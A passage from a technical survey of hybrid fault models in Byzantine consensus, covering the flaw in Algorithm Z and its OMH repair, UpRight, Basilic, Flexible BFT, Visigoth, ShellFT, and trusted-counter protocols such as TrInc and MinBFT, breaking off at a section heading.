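The published proof follows the one for OM. It includes a lemma that all correct receivers get the right value from a correct transmitter, but the argument omits the case where that value is E. Although a correct transmitter never starts out with E, correct receivers act as transmitters when they relay, and after a crash they have to send E.

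The flaw may not have affected any aircraft. According to Lincoln and Rushby, the algorithm used in MAFT apparently did not have it, and Michelle McElvany Hugue and others at Allied-Signal had developed corrected versions of Algorithm Z.

### Three repairs that fail

Z uses E to mean two different things. An E can mean that a receiver has sent nothing usable, in which case the others should ignore it. It can also mean that a working receiver is reporting that the transmitter sent nothing, which the others should count as evidence.

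The natural fix is to add a second value, RE, for "reported error". A receiver that gets nothing from the transmitter records E but passes on RE, and receivers discard only E's. In the counterexample, B would discard its own E and be left with two RE's and F's "open", so it would settle on RE. C and D would do the same.

This version fails against an asymmetric transmitter, even with four replicas. Suppose A sends garbage to B, the value RE to C and "open" to D. B records E, which it will leave out of its own vote, but it sends RE to the others. The votes are then:

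| Receiver | From A | Through the others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | E (discarded) | RE, "open" | no majority, so the default |
| C | RE | RE, "open" | RE |
| D | "open" | RE, RE | RE |

B disagrees with C and D because it discarded a vote that they counted.

The next repair has B treat an error from the transmitter as RE in its own vote too, and discard only the E's that come from other receivers. This fixes the case above, but the replicas now record a crashed transmitter as RE instead of E, which can produce the wrong result when there are two relay rounds. For example, if there are six replicas, a correct transmitter may send "open" while three of the receivers have crashed. The two working receivers use the inner runs of the algorithm to establish what each crashed replica relayed, and get RE each time. In the final vote, three RE's beat two "open"s, even though the bound allows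 this combination, since 6 > 3 + 2.

A third repair converts RE back to E whenever it wins a vote. This correctly removes crashed receivers from the final vote. But a working replica sometimes has to send RE to report another replica's crash. The vote converts that RE to E, and the other replicas discard the message as though its sender had crashed, which is the same confusion as in Algorithm Z, one level further up.

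### How OMH keeps the errors apart

Lincoln and Rushby concluded that a single value for reported errors is not enough, because additional rounds produce reports of reports. Their algorithm, OMH ("Oral Messages, Hybrid"), marks reports with a wrapper, R. R(E) means "I report an error", R(R(E)) means "I report that someone reported an error", and so on. A matching function, UnR, removes one wrapper.

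OMH(0) is the same as OM(0), except that a receiver records E when it gets nothing usable. For larger m, OMH(m) follows these steps:

1. The transmitter sends its value to every receiver.
2. Each receiver records that value, or E if it was missing or detectably bad. It wraps what it recorded and sends the result to all the receivers, including itself, using OMH(m−1).
3. Each receiver discards the plain E's, takes the majority of everything else and removes one wrapper from the result. If there is no majority, it uses a value that depends only on the votes, so that receivers with the same votes choose the same value.

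In the counterexample, B, C and D each record E for the crashed transmitter and send R(E). Each then has three votes for R(E) and one vote from F, so R(E) wins. UnR turns it into E, and all three agree that A has failed. The program can then, for example, leave the gate where it is, and every correct replica will do the same.

The wrappers also avoid the problems in the failed repairs. A receiver counts its own report the same way the other receivers do, so an asymmetric transmitter can't make it discard a vote that the others keep. With two relay rounds, a crashed receiver's value loses its wrapper in the inner run and comes out as plain E, which the final vote discards. A working replica that reports a crash sends R(E), which goes through the inner run with an extra wrapper and comes out as R(E) again.

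This adds little overhead in practice. A replica can send ordinary commands such as "open" without wrappers, and with one relay round the system needs only two extra values, E and R(E).

The proof shows that correct replicas get the transmitter's value if the transmitter is correct, E if its fault is benign, and the wrong value it actually sent if its fault is symmetric. OMH makes the replicas act together on a bad sensor reading, and they would need a second sensor to detect that the reading is bad.

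### What six replicas survive

Lincoln and Rushby list the largest combinations of faults that six replicas can survive at the same time with OMH and one relay round:

| Asymmetric | Symmetric | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 |

Under the classical analysis, OM with one relay round tolerates a single fault in the same six machines.

The last row exceeds the general bound, which would allow only four benign faults. When all faults are benign, there are no wrong votes to outvote, and Lincoln and Rushby prove that n > m is enough. They admit that the guarantee means little once fewer than two correct replicas are left to agree.

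The third and fourth rows follow from the first two, because an asymmetric replica may do anything, including send the same wrong value to everyone. A system that survives one asymmetric and one symmetric fault therefore also survives two symmetric ones. With the number of rounds fixed, tolerating a fault of either class takes the same number of replicas. But asymmetric faults also require relay rounds, which can do harm. Suppose A is correct and sends "open" to B, C and D, and C and D are symmetric-faulty. Without a relay round, B acts on A's command. With one, C and D both report "shut" and outvote A. A designer who leaves out the relay round to avoid this assumes that no fault will be asymmetric.

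Some of the gain over tolerating a single fault comes from counting faults by class and needs no new algorithm. Lincoln and Rushby point out that plain OM with one relay round already survives two faults among six replicas if at most one of the faults is asymmetric. The classical analysis does not show this because it has only one class of fault. OMH adds the ability to survive more silent replicas, as in the rows with two or five benign faults.

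The effect on reliability can be large. Powell's machines each fail with probability 0.00023 during a ten-hour mission. If they fail independently and 1% of the faults are asymmetric, two of six replicas will have asymmetric faults in about 0.08 missions per billion, and three will have faults of any kind in about 0.24. Even if every triple fault were fatal, the system would fail in about 0.3 missions per billion, compared with 313 for Powell's four replicas and 0.4 for his seven.

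This advantage depends on the assumption that only 1% of faults are asymmetric. If 10% are, the six replicas lose about 8 missions in a billion. If all are, they lose about 780, more than four replicas would, because there are more machines to fail. Six replicas do better than four as long as fewer than about 63% of faults are asymmetric. That condition is far easier to meet than the one for Powell's crash-only pair, because six replicas can always tolerate one fault of any kind.

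*On reliability modelling of fault-tolerant distributed systems* (Thambidurai, Park and Trivedi, 1989) derives a general formula for the reliability and mean time to failure of systems with several classes of fault. Lincoln and Rushby report that the formula shows better reliability under plausible assumptions. The calculations were for Algorithm Z, which doesn't work, but they also apply to OMH.

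### What the machine-checked proofs found

Lincoln and Rushby admit that they too wrote convincing proofs for repairs that turned out to be wrong, so Thambidurai and Park were not unusually careless. Lincoln and Rushby found a correct algorithm only while working with PVS, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows.

Proofs about mixed faults are easy to get wrong because they have many cases. The argument for OM considers only correct and Byzantine replicas, while the hybrid model has four kinds of replica. Any of them may be the transmitter, and the algorithm calls itself with a different transmitter at each level. The case overlooked in Algorithm Z appears only when a correct replica relays another replica's silence. Anyone who thinks of the transmitter as the original source of a command will miss it. The proof of validity alone takes more than a hundred printed pages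 in PVS, compared with about a page in ordinary mathematics.

Lincoln and Rushby thought they could have found all the errors they knew of with less effort, by having a computer search every case with one relay round, up to six replicas and five possible values. Such a search can't prove that the algorithm works for larger systems, but it would have spared them some incorrect repairs.

Rushby (1994), in *A Formally Verified Algorithm for Clock Synchronization Under a Hybrid Fault Model*, applied the same approach to synchronizing clocks. He made a simple change to an existing algorithm so that it could tolerate more faults of the milder kinds, and he again had a computer check the proof because there were more cases. Jones and Pike later checked versions of OMH that are closer to a real implementation, with explicit messages and replicas that do not run in lockstep. Their result covers one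 relay round and any number of replicas. Their paper prints the condition on n with the inequality reversed.

Even a machine-checked proof does nothing for assumption coverage, since PVS can't establish that a second replica will not become asymmetric in flight.

### A second algorithm with the opposite mistake

Meyer and Pradhan published another algorithm for mixed faults in 1991, which uses only two fault classes. "Dormant" faults are roughly omission and timing faults, and the rest are Byzantine. Siu, Chin and Yang found two errors in the algorithm in *A Note on Consensus on Dual Failure Modes* (1996).

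In their first counterexample, a correct transmitter sends the value 1 to five receivers, three of which are silent throughout. The algorithm replaces each message missing in the last round with a fixed value, such as 0. If that value is 0, the three substituted zeros outvote the real 1s, and the two working receivers fail to settle on 1. The algorithm violates a principle stated by Siu and colleagues, that "an absentee's vote should not be counted".

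Algorithm Z had the opposite flaw. It correctly ignored silent replicas, but it also ignored the working replicas that reported the silence. Siu and colleagues repaired it by using one value for an absent vote and a numbered series of values for reports of absence. They note that this works in the same way as OMH.

The other error was in the number of replicas. Meyer and Pradhan required n > 3a + b, where b now counts the dormant faults. Siu and colleagues show that seven replicas do not survive one Byzantine fault and three dormant ones, even though they meet this requirement (7 > 6). With seven replicas, the algorithm uses two relay rounds. When one working receiver relays the transmitter's value, the only other replicas still sending messages are one working receiver and the Byzantine one. Their messages contradict each other, and there is no third vote to break the tie.

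The corrected condition is n > 2a + b + ⌊(n−1)/3⌋, where the last term is (n−1)/3 rounded down. This is Thambidurai and Park's bound with no symmetric faults and m set to that last term. Meyer and Pradhan's algorithm always runs the largest number of rounds that could be useful with n replicas, so the designer doesn't have to specify in advance how many faults will be Byzantine. It needs eight replicas to tolerate one Byzantine and three dormant faults, while OMH with a single relay round needs only seven, provided the designer is right that at most one fault will be Byzantine.

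### Fitting the model to the faults

The choice of limits and rounds therefore depends on how often each kind of fault occurs. Latronico and Koopman (2005), in *Design Time Reliability Analysis of Distributed Fault Tolerance Algorithms*, studied this for clock synchronization and group membership, the service that tracks which replicas are still working. They found that a hybrid fault model gives high reliability only if it matches the types and rates of physical faults the system will encounter.

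Latronico and Koopman also looked at what a system does after it detects a fault. A system that leaves faulty replicas in place may have too many active faults at once, but one that expels replicas too readily may run out of good ones. Most of the failures Driscoll describes are transient, so a replica that has suffered one may be healthy a moment later. By comparing three strategies for expelling replicas, they showed that it helps to distinguish transient faults from permanent ones.

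In most of their cases, one type of fault accounted for most of the probability of failure, and the same is true of the six replicas above. If 1% of faults are asymmetric, triple faults are the main danger, but at 10%, pairs of asymmetric faults cause almost all the failures. With a seventh replica and one relay round, the system will survive one asymmetric and three benign faults. With two relay rounds, it will survive two asymmetric faults, but only two benign ones alongside a single asymmetric one. The second round is worth having if 10% of faults are asymmetric, but at 1% the choice is much closer and depends on how many of the remaining faults are silent.

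## Separate limits for silent and for lying replicas

The Thambidurai–Park classes suit machines such as flight computers, where receivers can tell that a message is missing. Most replicated services run on ordinary servers and networks, where a silent replica may only be slow. Designers can still count faults by class in these services, but tolerating each silent fault takes more replicas. They usually separate replicas that fall silent, which threaten liveness, from replicas that act wrongly, which threaten safety as well.

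### UpRight

*UpRight Cluster Services* (Clement, Kapritsos and colleagues, 2009) describes a software library for adding Byzantine fault tolerance to data-centre services that already tolerate crashes. The paper divides all faults into two classes. In an omission fault, a replica fails to send messages but sends nothing wrong, so crashes belong to this class. Every other fault, such as sending a command that the protocol doesn't call for, is a commission fault.

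The designer sets two limits, u for faults of all kinds and r for commission faults. The system needs

n = 2u + r + 1

replicas, and the formula follows from the same quorum argument as 3f+1. A replica can wait for at most n − u votes, and any two groups of that size share at least 2(n − u) − n = n − 2u members. Up to r of the shared members may lie about how they voted earlier, so the groups have to share at least r + 1. A replica that only falls silent doesn't add to r, because whatever it does send is true.

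For two faults, the numbers are:

| Faults to tolerate | Replicas | Quorum | Smallest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two crashes (u = 2, r = 0) | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Two faults, at most one of them a commission fault (u = 2, r = 1) | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Two Byzantine faults (u = 2, r = 2) | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Protecting against one lying replica therefore requires one extra machine. UpRight separates ordering requests from executing them, and only u + r + 1 of the replicas, here four of the six, need to execute them. A client accepts an answer once r + 1 replicas, here two, return it. Even if two of the four are faulty, the other two will return the correct answer.

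If c is the number of faults that are only omissions, then u = r + c and the requirement becomes n = 3r + 2c + 1. Tolerating each silent replica requires two more machines here, against one in the Thambidurai–Park model, because the other replicas can't reliably detect that it has failed.

With more than u omission faults, the service stops until enough replicas recover, but it never makes a wrong decision. With more than r commission faults, it may make wrong decisions, such as opening the gate on one side of the dam and shutting it on the other.

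A silent fault can also become a lying one. If a replica loses its memory in a power cut, restarts and votes again, it may contradict its earlier vote, which the other replicas will see as equivocation. Clement and colleagues prevent this by having replicas write their decisions to disk before acting on them, so the service stays safe even if every machine loses power at once. PBFT assumed that only a few machines would ever lose their memory together.

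Clement and colleagues tried the library on two widely used services. Throughput fell by about 31% for Zookeeper, which other programs use to coordinate their work. For the file system HDFS, it fell by about 30% for writes and 4% for reads.

### Basilic and the deceitful fault

UpRight's commission class includes both a replica that broadcasts gibberish, which every receiver will discard, and one that tries to make the others disagree. *Basilic* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2022) sorts faults into three classes according to which property they endanger.

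A deceitful replica sends conflicting messages, such as a vote for "open" to B and a vote for "shut" to C in the same round. Each message would be proper on its own, but no correct replica could send both, and together they can help lead two groups of correct replicas to different decisions. A deceitful replica may alternate between sending conflicting messages and following the protocol, and it may keep trying even if it never succeeds, but it cannot deviate in any other way.

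A benign replica is faulty but never sends conflicting messages. It may crash, send stale messages or send gibberish. This definition is broader than Thambidurai and Park's. A replica that sends the same wrong command to everyone is benign here because it does nothing to make correct replicas disagree. Thambidurai and Park would call it symmetric.

A Byzantine replica may do anything. One that sends conflicting messages and then crashes is neither deceitful nor benign, so it counts as Byzantine.

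With t Byzantine, d deceitful and q benign replicas, consensus under partial synchrony is possible exactly when

n > 3t + d + 2q

Ten replicas can therefore survive three Byzantine faults, since 3 × 3 = 9. They can also survive one Byzantine, two deceitful and two benign faults, since 3 + 2 + 4 = 9, even though half of the replicas are then faulty. With no deceitful faults, the bound is the same as UpRight's.

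The bound combines two conditions on the voting threshold h, the number of replicas that must vote for a value before it counts. The service must be able to decide without the q + t replicas that may be silent, so h can be at most n − q − t. To cause a disagreement, the d + t replicas that may equivocate have to complete two quorums, each with a different group of correct replicas. This is impossible if h > (n + d + t)/2. A suitable h exists only if (n + d + t)/2 is less than n − q − t, which rearranges to the bound. The conditions give h = 7 for both of the ten-replica mixes, so the designer doesn't have to know which mix will occur.

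Tolerating a deceitful fault requires only one additional replica because the others can expel the culprit. Suppose the Byzantine replica and the two benign ones stay silent, while the two deceitful ones vote "open" to some replicas and "shut" to others. With only five correct replicas, it is possible that neither command reaches the threshold of seven votes. When the timer runs out, the correct replicas exchange the signed votes they have received. Each contradictory pair proves that its sender is faulty. The correct replicas then exclude the two deceitful ones and lower the threshold by two, to five, which they can reach alone.

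This mechanism enforces part of the restriction, but the rest is a prediction about how deceitful replicas will behave. If the two deceitful replicas stopped, no one could prove they were at fault, so the threshold would stay at seven and the five correct replicas would wait forever.

By changing h, a designer can trade one kind of protection for the other. For ten replicas, the two conditions give:

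| Votes required (h) | Replicas that may fall silent | Replicas that may equivocate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 7 |

A Byzantine replica counts toward both limits, so seven votes is the best choice if all faults are Byzantine. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli suggest a lower threshold for a data centre behind a firewall, where most faults are crashes. They suggest a higher one for a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent parties maintain, because participants can steal assets by causing a disagreement, and owners watch their machines closely because a stopped machine earns nothing.

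### Attackers who want the service to keep running

Malkhi, Nayak and Ren (2019) had already defined a fault class by this kind of motive in *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance*. An alive-but-corrupt replica tries to break safety, but if it can't, it helps the service reach a decision as a correct replica would.

An attacker who breaks safety in a payment system can profit by spending the same money twice, once in each of two conflicting versions of the ledger. Stopping the system usually earns the attacker nothing and may even cost money, since replicas can collect fees while the service runs.

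In a proof, the designer treats alive-but-corrupt replicas as Byzantine when arguing for safety and as correct when arguing for liveness. Suppose 70 of 100 replicas must vote for a value to certify it, and a client waits for 80 votes before accepting it. Any group of 70 and any group of 80 share at least 50 members, so safety holds with up to 49 faulty replicas. Liveness requires 80 replicas to respond, so at most 20 may be Byzantine. The other 29 faulty replicas can be alive-but-corrupt. A standard protocol would tolerate 33 faults in total.

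Clients don't need to tell the replicas how many votes they are waiting for, so different clients can make different assumptions about the same service. A client can also wait for more votes on a payment of $1 million than on one of $5, because more replicas may collude over the larger sum. It can switch to a more cautious assumption after receiving conflicting votes. The protocol by Malkhi and colleagues guarantees that any two clients whose assumptions are correct will accept the same values. A client whose assumption is wrong may accept a payment that later disappears from the ledger.

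Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli object that an alive-but-corrupt replica has to know whether its attack will succeed, which they consider impossible to predict in a blockchain. Their deceitful replicas may keep attacking even when their attacks fail, and so can hold up decisions. This makes them harder to tolerate, so a protocol that survives a given number of deceitful faults also survives that many alive-but-corrupt ones, but the reverse need not hold. Flexible BFT does not expel replicas that keep attacking without success, so its liveness depends on the attacker's motive and on how well the attacker judges whether an attack will succeed.

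*Orcaella* (Kokoris Kogias and Sonnino, 2026) combines this class with separate limits of f Byzantine and c crashed replicas. Clients can choose between a fast decision, after two message delays, and a slower one, after four. The fast decision requires n ≥ 5f + 3c + 1 because a new leader has to recognise a value that some client may already have accepted, using reports from only n − f − c replicas. Up to 2f + c of those replicas may report a different value: the f + c that did not vote for the accepted one and f that lie. The truthful reports of the accepted value, of which there are at least n − 3f − 2c, have to outnumber these. To tolerate one Byzantine and one crashed replica, the fast decision needs nine replicas, while UpRight needs six.

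With about 100 replicas, they give three configurations:

| Byzantine limit (f) | Crash limit (c) | Offline replicas tolerated | Equivocators tolerated, fast decision | Equivocators tolerated, slow decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 30 | 5 | 40 |
| 12 | 13 | 25 | 12 | 49 |
| 16 | 6 | 22 | 16 | 54 |

The slow decision remains safe in the last configuration even if more than half of the replicas equivocate, but the system loses liveness. Once replicas find two conflicting certificates, they halt and run a recovery procedure, which works only if messages arrive within a known time.

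### Visigoth and the limit on slow replicas

UpRight's formula contains u twice because the service has to proceed without u replicas that may have crashed, but they may instead be correct and slow, and may later form a quorum of their own. In *Visigoth Fault Tolerance*, Porto, Leitão and colleagues (2015) argue that so many replicas are unlikely to be slow at once in a well-run data centre. They add a limit s on the number of correct replicas that can appear slow to any one replica.

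They also replace r with o, a limit on commission faults that are correlated, meaning that the wrong messages could count towards the same decision. Corrupted memory on two machines is unlikely to produce the same wrong vote, so the total number of commission faults can exceed o without endangering safety. The requirement is

n = u + min(u, s) + o + 1

With a limit of three faults in total, one slow replica and no commission faults, this gives five replicas, compared with seven in an ordinary crash-tolerant system. Allowing one commission fault raises the number to six, compared with eight for UpRight and ten for a fully Byzantine design.

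In the five-replica system, a replica first tries to collect four votes. If only two have arrived by the timeout, it may act on those two, even though two pairs chosen from five replicas need not overlap. Three replicas have not answered and at most one of them is slow, so at least two have crashed. At most three are still running, and any two pairs chosen from three replicas share a member. The protocol collects votes a second time before relying on this overlap, because a replica may have answered one replica and then crashed before answering another.

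Needing fewer replicas makes safety depend on timing. If the network splits the five replicas into a pair and a group of three, each side may assume the other has crashed, and the two may send the gate opposite commands. UpRight would stop the smaller side. Porto and colleagues therefore offer an extension in which a replica needs permission before it uses a small quorum. A separate service, which decides by majority, refuses any small quorum that doesn't overlap enough with those it has already allowed. If too many replicas are slow, the system then stalls instead of issuing conflicting commands. One such service can serve many groups of replicas, so most of the reduction in replicas remains.

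Visigoth needs a separate limit for slow replicas, whereas cross fault tolerance puts faulty and cut-off replicas under a single limit. Porto and colleagues measured slowness in groups of seven processes. On Amazon's cloud, a process always had six replies within a second, but the seventh sometimes took tens of seconds. Allowing for one slow replica therefore allows a much shorter timeout.

*The Tortoise and the Hare* (Porto, Leitão and colleagues, 2018) is a larger study that covered two public clouds, a company's cluster and a research institute's. Most messages were fast, but a few took far longer. In three of the four environments, the processes in a group almost always agreed on which of them were slow, and a slow process was usually slow even to answer its own messages. This suggests that the machines caused the delays, not the network. Long delays were most strongly associated with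 garbage collection, in which a program pauses to reclaim unused memory.

### ShellFT and hardening only some steps

All the limits so far apply to whole replicas. *Hard Shell, Reliable Core* (Lawniczak and Distler, 2025) criticises UpRight and Visigoth for this, because some steps of a protocol are more exposed to attack than others, or do more harm when they go wrong. Its framework, ShellFT, splits the protocol into small programs that each perform one step, and runs several copies of each. The designer chooses which steps must withstand Byzantine faults, and these form the shell. ShellFT assumes that all other programs can only crash, but it makes those that receive messages from the shell compare the messages with each other.

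Lawniczak and Distler built two main examples. MINAS hardens the steps that deal with clients, assuming that attackers will come from outside the data centre. SENTRY hardens the steps that could break safety, such as proposing an order for requests and executing them. They chose safety because a client is usually better off with no answer than with a wrong one, and because operators can detect a stalled service more easily than an inconsistent one.

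The main saving is in how much software has to be written in different versions so that one bug doesn't affect every copy. To tolerate one fault, a conventional design needs different versions of the equivalent of 24 small programs. MINAS needs seven and SENTRY eight.

In Lawniczak and Distler's tests, MINAS and SENTRY both survived a program that forged results. When they made the program that proposes the order of requests equivocate, the replicas in MINAS ended up in different states, while SENTRY replaced the faulty program and continued. Running the shell on separate machines helps keep an attacker out of the other steps, but it does not guarantee that those steps will fail only by crashing.

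### How accurately a designer has to know the split

The main objection to separate limits is that nobody measures in advance how many failures will be silent and how many will be lies. A designer who sets u = 2 and r = 1 is predicting that two replicas will not act wrongly at the same time, usually without any record of how often replicas of that kind do so.

Clement and colleagues give three reasons for making the prediction anyway. They expect omissions to be more common than commissions. Operators already decide how many crashes to tolerate, and can add protection against commission faults one machine at a time. And a cluster may be able to usefully tolerate only one or a few independent commission faults, because no limit helps if a bug gives an intruder control of every replica.

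The first reason is an expectation, not a measurement, but the limit can be useful even if the estimate is rough. If faults in Powell's machines are independent and one in 400 is a wrong action, as the data-centre figures from Frank and colleagues suggest, five crash-tolerant replicas lose about 2,850 missions in a billion, nearly all because a single replica acts wrongly. UpRight's six replicas lose about 0.24 in a billion, and seven Byzantine-tolerant replicas lose about 0.42.

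Adding a sixth replica reduces the losses if more than about one fault in ten million is a wrong action, so hardly any designer needs data to justify it. Choosing six replicas over seven requires more evidence, because six do better only if fewer than about one fault in 66 is a wrong action. An engineer could be 95% confident of this after examining about 200 faults and finding no wrong actions, compared with 5,250 for Powell's crash-only pair.

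This comparison treats a stalled service and a wrong decision as equally bad. If only wrong decisions matter, seven replicas are better than six whatever the split, because it takes three lying replicas to cause a wrong decision in a group of seven and only two in a group of six.

Common-cause faults support the third reason. If 1% of the wrong actions come from a bug that affects every replica at once, the bug will make each system fail in about six missions per billion. Independent faults cause far fewer failures in either system, and the seventh machine does not prevent those caused by the bug.

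Measurement could replace some of the guesswork in setting these limits. The timing studies do this for Visigoth's limit on slow replicas, but not for its limit on commission faults. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) outlines a way to estimate two limits from calibration data for AI components that approve changes to a system, one on how many replicas approve the same invalid change and one on how many give no usable answer.

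Past faults do not reliably predict what an attacker will do, however. An attacker who controls two replicas can make them fall silent or lie, and will choose whichever the designer allowed for least. *Mixed Fault Tolerance Protocols with Trusted Execution Environment* (Gao, Dang and colleagues, 2022) therefore bases the split between silent and lying replicas on hardware. Some replicas run the whole protocol inside a protected area of the processor that the rest of the machine cannot tamper with, so an attacker who takes over such a machine can stop the protocol but cannot make it equivocate. The design needs 3f + 2 replicas to tolerate f faults, so it saves no machines, but it gains speed by preferring the protected replicas as leaders.

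## Limiting what a faulty replica can do: trusted parts and accidental corruption

The protected replicas in Gao and Chang's design run the whole protocol inside secure hardware. Preventing equivocation requires protecting much less. In the trusted-component model, a replica may be Byzantine except for one small part, which either works correctly or stops. That part can be little more than a counter and a secret key. Other designs limit what a faulty replica can do without protecting any part of it. They assume that its errors are accidental and that an accident will not put the same wrong value into two separate copies of the data.

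Equivocation is the behaviour to target because it increases the number of replicas needed to tolerate Byzantine faults. *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement* (Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen, 2012) traces the requirement n > 3f to it. If every processor receives every message on a global broadcast channel, n > 2f is enough. Ordinary networks have no such channel, but a trusted counter can take its place.

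### A counter that signs each number once

Levin, Douceur and colleagues (2009), in *TrInc*, describe a small device called a trinket, which can plug into a replica's machine through a USB port. It holds a counter that never goes down and a private key that never leaves the device. Suppose replica A leads the sluice-gate group and its counter stands at 6. To send "open", A goes through these steps:

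1. A gives the trinket a hash of the message (a short fingerprint) and the next number, 7.
2. The trinket checks that 7 is not below the counter's current value.
3. It signs a statement, called an attestation, which contains the identities of the trinket and the counter, the old value 6, the new value 7 and the hash. It then moves the counter to 7.
4. A sends the command together with the attestation.

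A can ask for an attestation for 7 again, but the new one will show 7 as both the old and the new value. Receivers treat that only as a report of the counter's current value, not as a numbered message.

Now suppose A sends "open" to B as message 7 and then tries to send "shut" to C. The trinket can attach "shut" only to 8 or a higher number. C last received message 6 from A, so it detects that message 7 is missing and does not process message 8. If A supplies message 7, C receives the "open" command too. If A withholds it, C ignores everything A sends afterwards. Either way, B and C never accept different commands as A's seventh message.

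*Vivisecting the Dissection* (Bessani, Correia and colleagues, 2023) calls this detecting equivocation, because A can still sign two contradictory commands under different numbers. MinBFT, a well-known protocol, works this way. Another protocol, Hybster, prevents the contradiction because its trusted part signs only one message for each combination of leader's term, sequence position and protocol step. C can then accept a message without checking A's earlier ones, but the trusted part has to contain some of the protocol's rules.

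Before TrInc, A2M (attested append-only memory) kept a whole log of messages in the protected part. Levin and colleagues rebuilt it with two counters per log and unprotected storage. They also show that a counter uses close to the minimum protected memory needed. If a device has to sign n messages but can be in fewer than n different states, it must sign two messages from the same state. It then has no memory of the first when it signs the second, so its owner can equivocate. A billion messages therefore require at least 30 bits of protected memory.

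The counter does not check whether a command is right. A can still send "shut" to everyone when the gauge calls for "open", which is a symmetric fault in Thambidurai and Park's terms, or send nothing to some receivers, which is an asymmetric one. But it can no longer get two receivers to accept different values.

### Why 2f+1 replicas are then enough

Without trusted parts, any two quorums must share at least f+1 replicas. Even a faulty replica with a trusted counter cannot cast two different votes for the same position, so one shared replica is enough. With 2f+1 replicas, any two quorums of f+1 share at least one.

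Suppose there are three replicas, A, B and C, where A is faulty and a decision needs two votes. If A and B have voted for "open", a decision for "shut" would need votes from A and C. A has already used the number that a vote for "shut" would require, so it cannot cast one.

A could try to cheat later, when a new leader asks what the group has decided so far. B may be unreachable then, so that only A can report the vote for "open". But A has to present its numbered messages without a gap, so the new leader will notice if A leaves out that vote.

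According to Bessani and colleagues, a 2004 design was the first to need only 2f+1 replicas, using a trusted component distributed over the machines. A2M achieved the same in 2007 with a separate component on each machine. MinBFT reduced the component to a single counter and cut normal operation from PBFT's three phases to two. Using fewer replicas saves hardware and reduces the number of different software versions that operators have to find and maintain.

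### Why the counter also needs signatures

Clement, Junqueira and colleagues (2012) proved in *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* that preventing equivocation is not enough to reduce the number of replicas, although the early papers on A2M and TrInc gave the impression that it was. In an asynchronous network, a system with only non-equivocation or only transferable signatures still requires more than 3f replicas. A signature is transferable if C can check A's signature on a message forwarded by B.

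Suppose three replicas have counters but no transferable signatures. A is correct and sends "open", but its messages to C are delayed. B is faulty and reports to C that A sent "shut". B can send everyone the same false report, so it is not equivocating. C cannot wait for A, because A may have crashed after sending "shut" to B, which would leave C with only B's report. Without transferable signatures, C cannot check that report, so it shuts its gate while A opens its own.

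With transferable signatures, B would need A's signature on "shut", which it cannot forge. But signatures alone fail under partial synchrony, because B and C may have to act before they can compare A's signed commands.

With both mechanisms, 2f+1 replicas are enough to tolerate f Byzantine faults. Clement and colleagues prove this with a general method for turning any protocol that tolerates f crashes into one that tolerates f Byzantine faults, using the same number of replicas and messages. Each message carries the sender's numbered history, including the signed messages the sender received. The receiver runs a copy of the sender's program on those inputs and accepts the message only if the copy produces the same output. A faulty replica can then do little except follow the protocol or stop sending messages. Clement and colleagues say the method is too slow to use as is, because every receiver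 replays almost the whole system's history.

A2M and TrInc use signed attestations that other replicas can check, so their protocols work with 2f+1 replicas. The proof matters for designers who would leave out the signatures to save time.

### The case against 2f+1

Gupta, Rahnama and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dissecting BFT Consensus* that designers should go back to 3f+1 replicas and use trusted parts to make Byzantine protocols faster. They give three reasons, and Bessani and colleagues reply to each.

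The first is that a client may get no answer. Suppose A is a faulty leader. It sends a command to B but not to C, and B's messages to C are delayed. A and B form a quorum and commit the command. B sends the result to the client, but A does not. The client needs two matching results, since a single one might come from a faulty replica. With only one, it complains to all three replicas. C, which has not received the command, votes to replace the leader, but a replacement also takes two votes. B does not vote for one, because it has already carried out the command. After voting, C must discard late messages from the old leader's term, so the client may have to wait for the next checkpoint, when replicas exchange saved states.

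Bessani and colleagues accept that this problem is real but say that trusted parts do not cause it. PBFT has a similar problem when clients read data through a shortcut that requires more matching replies. The remedy is for each replica that commits a command to forward the decision, with proof, to the others. By their calculation, with 500 commands in a batch, this adds 2% more messages per command in a group that tolerates ten faults and 5% in one that tolerates thirty. For 256-byte commands, it increases bandwidth use by 10% in the smaller group and 89% in the larger, before any compression of the proofs. The remedy therefore adds little overhead in small groups, but Gupta and colleagues have a point about large ones.

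Their second objection is that some hardware lets an attacker reset the counter to an earlier value. Many prototypes run the counter in Intel SGX, a protected area inside some processors. SGX can save the counter to disk in encrypted form but cannot tell whether a saved copy is the latest. If A controls the machine, it can get a signature on "open" as message 7, restart the counter from an old copy set to 6, and get a signature on "shut" as message 7. Hardware counters that resist this attack take tens of milliseconds per use and wear out after a limited number of writes.

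Hybster avoids the attack by never saving the counter or its key to disk. A restarted trusted part loses its key and cannot sign anything, so the other replicas treat it as crashed. This preserves safety but weakens liveness, because a power cut that stops more than f trusted parts halts the service even after the machines come back. UpRight's replicas, by contrast, can resume from their disks. For a planned restart, Bessani and colleagues suggest that an administrator save the counter and reinstall it afterwards, which means trusting the administrator not to install an old value. They acknowledge that recovery and membership changes still need work in systems with trusted parts.

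The third objection is that a counter that only goes up slows a replica down, because the replica must sign messages in order and so cannot work on many decisions at once. Gupta and colleagues measured up to 185% more throughput for their own protocols, which have 3f+1 replicas and use only the leader's counter, than for existing protocols with 2f+1. Bessani and colleagues answer that designers chose a single counter to keep the trusted part simple, and that a replica can run several side by side, as Hybster does. They also calculate that a leader needs about 50% more bandwidth to serve the f extra replicas. These arguments are about implementations, and neither side shows that the 2f+1 bound is wrong.

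Gupta and colleagues' alternative lets a leader create new counters, but their description does not explain how other replicas know which one is current. Bessani and colleagues point out that a faulty leader could then create two counters, attach "open" to number 7 on one and "shut" to number 7 on the other, and send each message to a different replica. The leader could do this even if both counters worked as specified. Designers have continued to use trusted parts since then. *Fides* (2025), for example, uses them for consensus in asynchronous networks.

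### If the trusted part is broken

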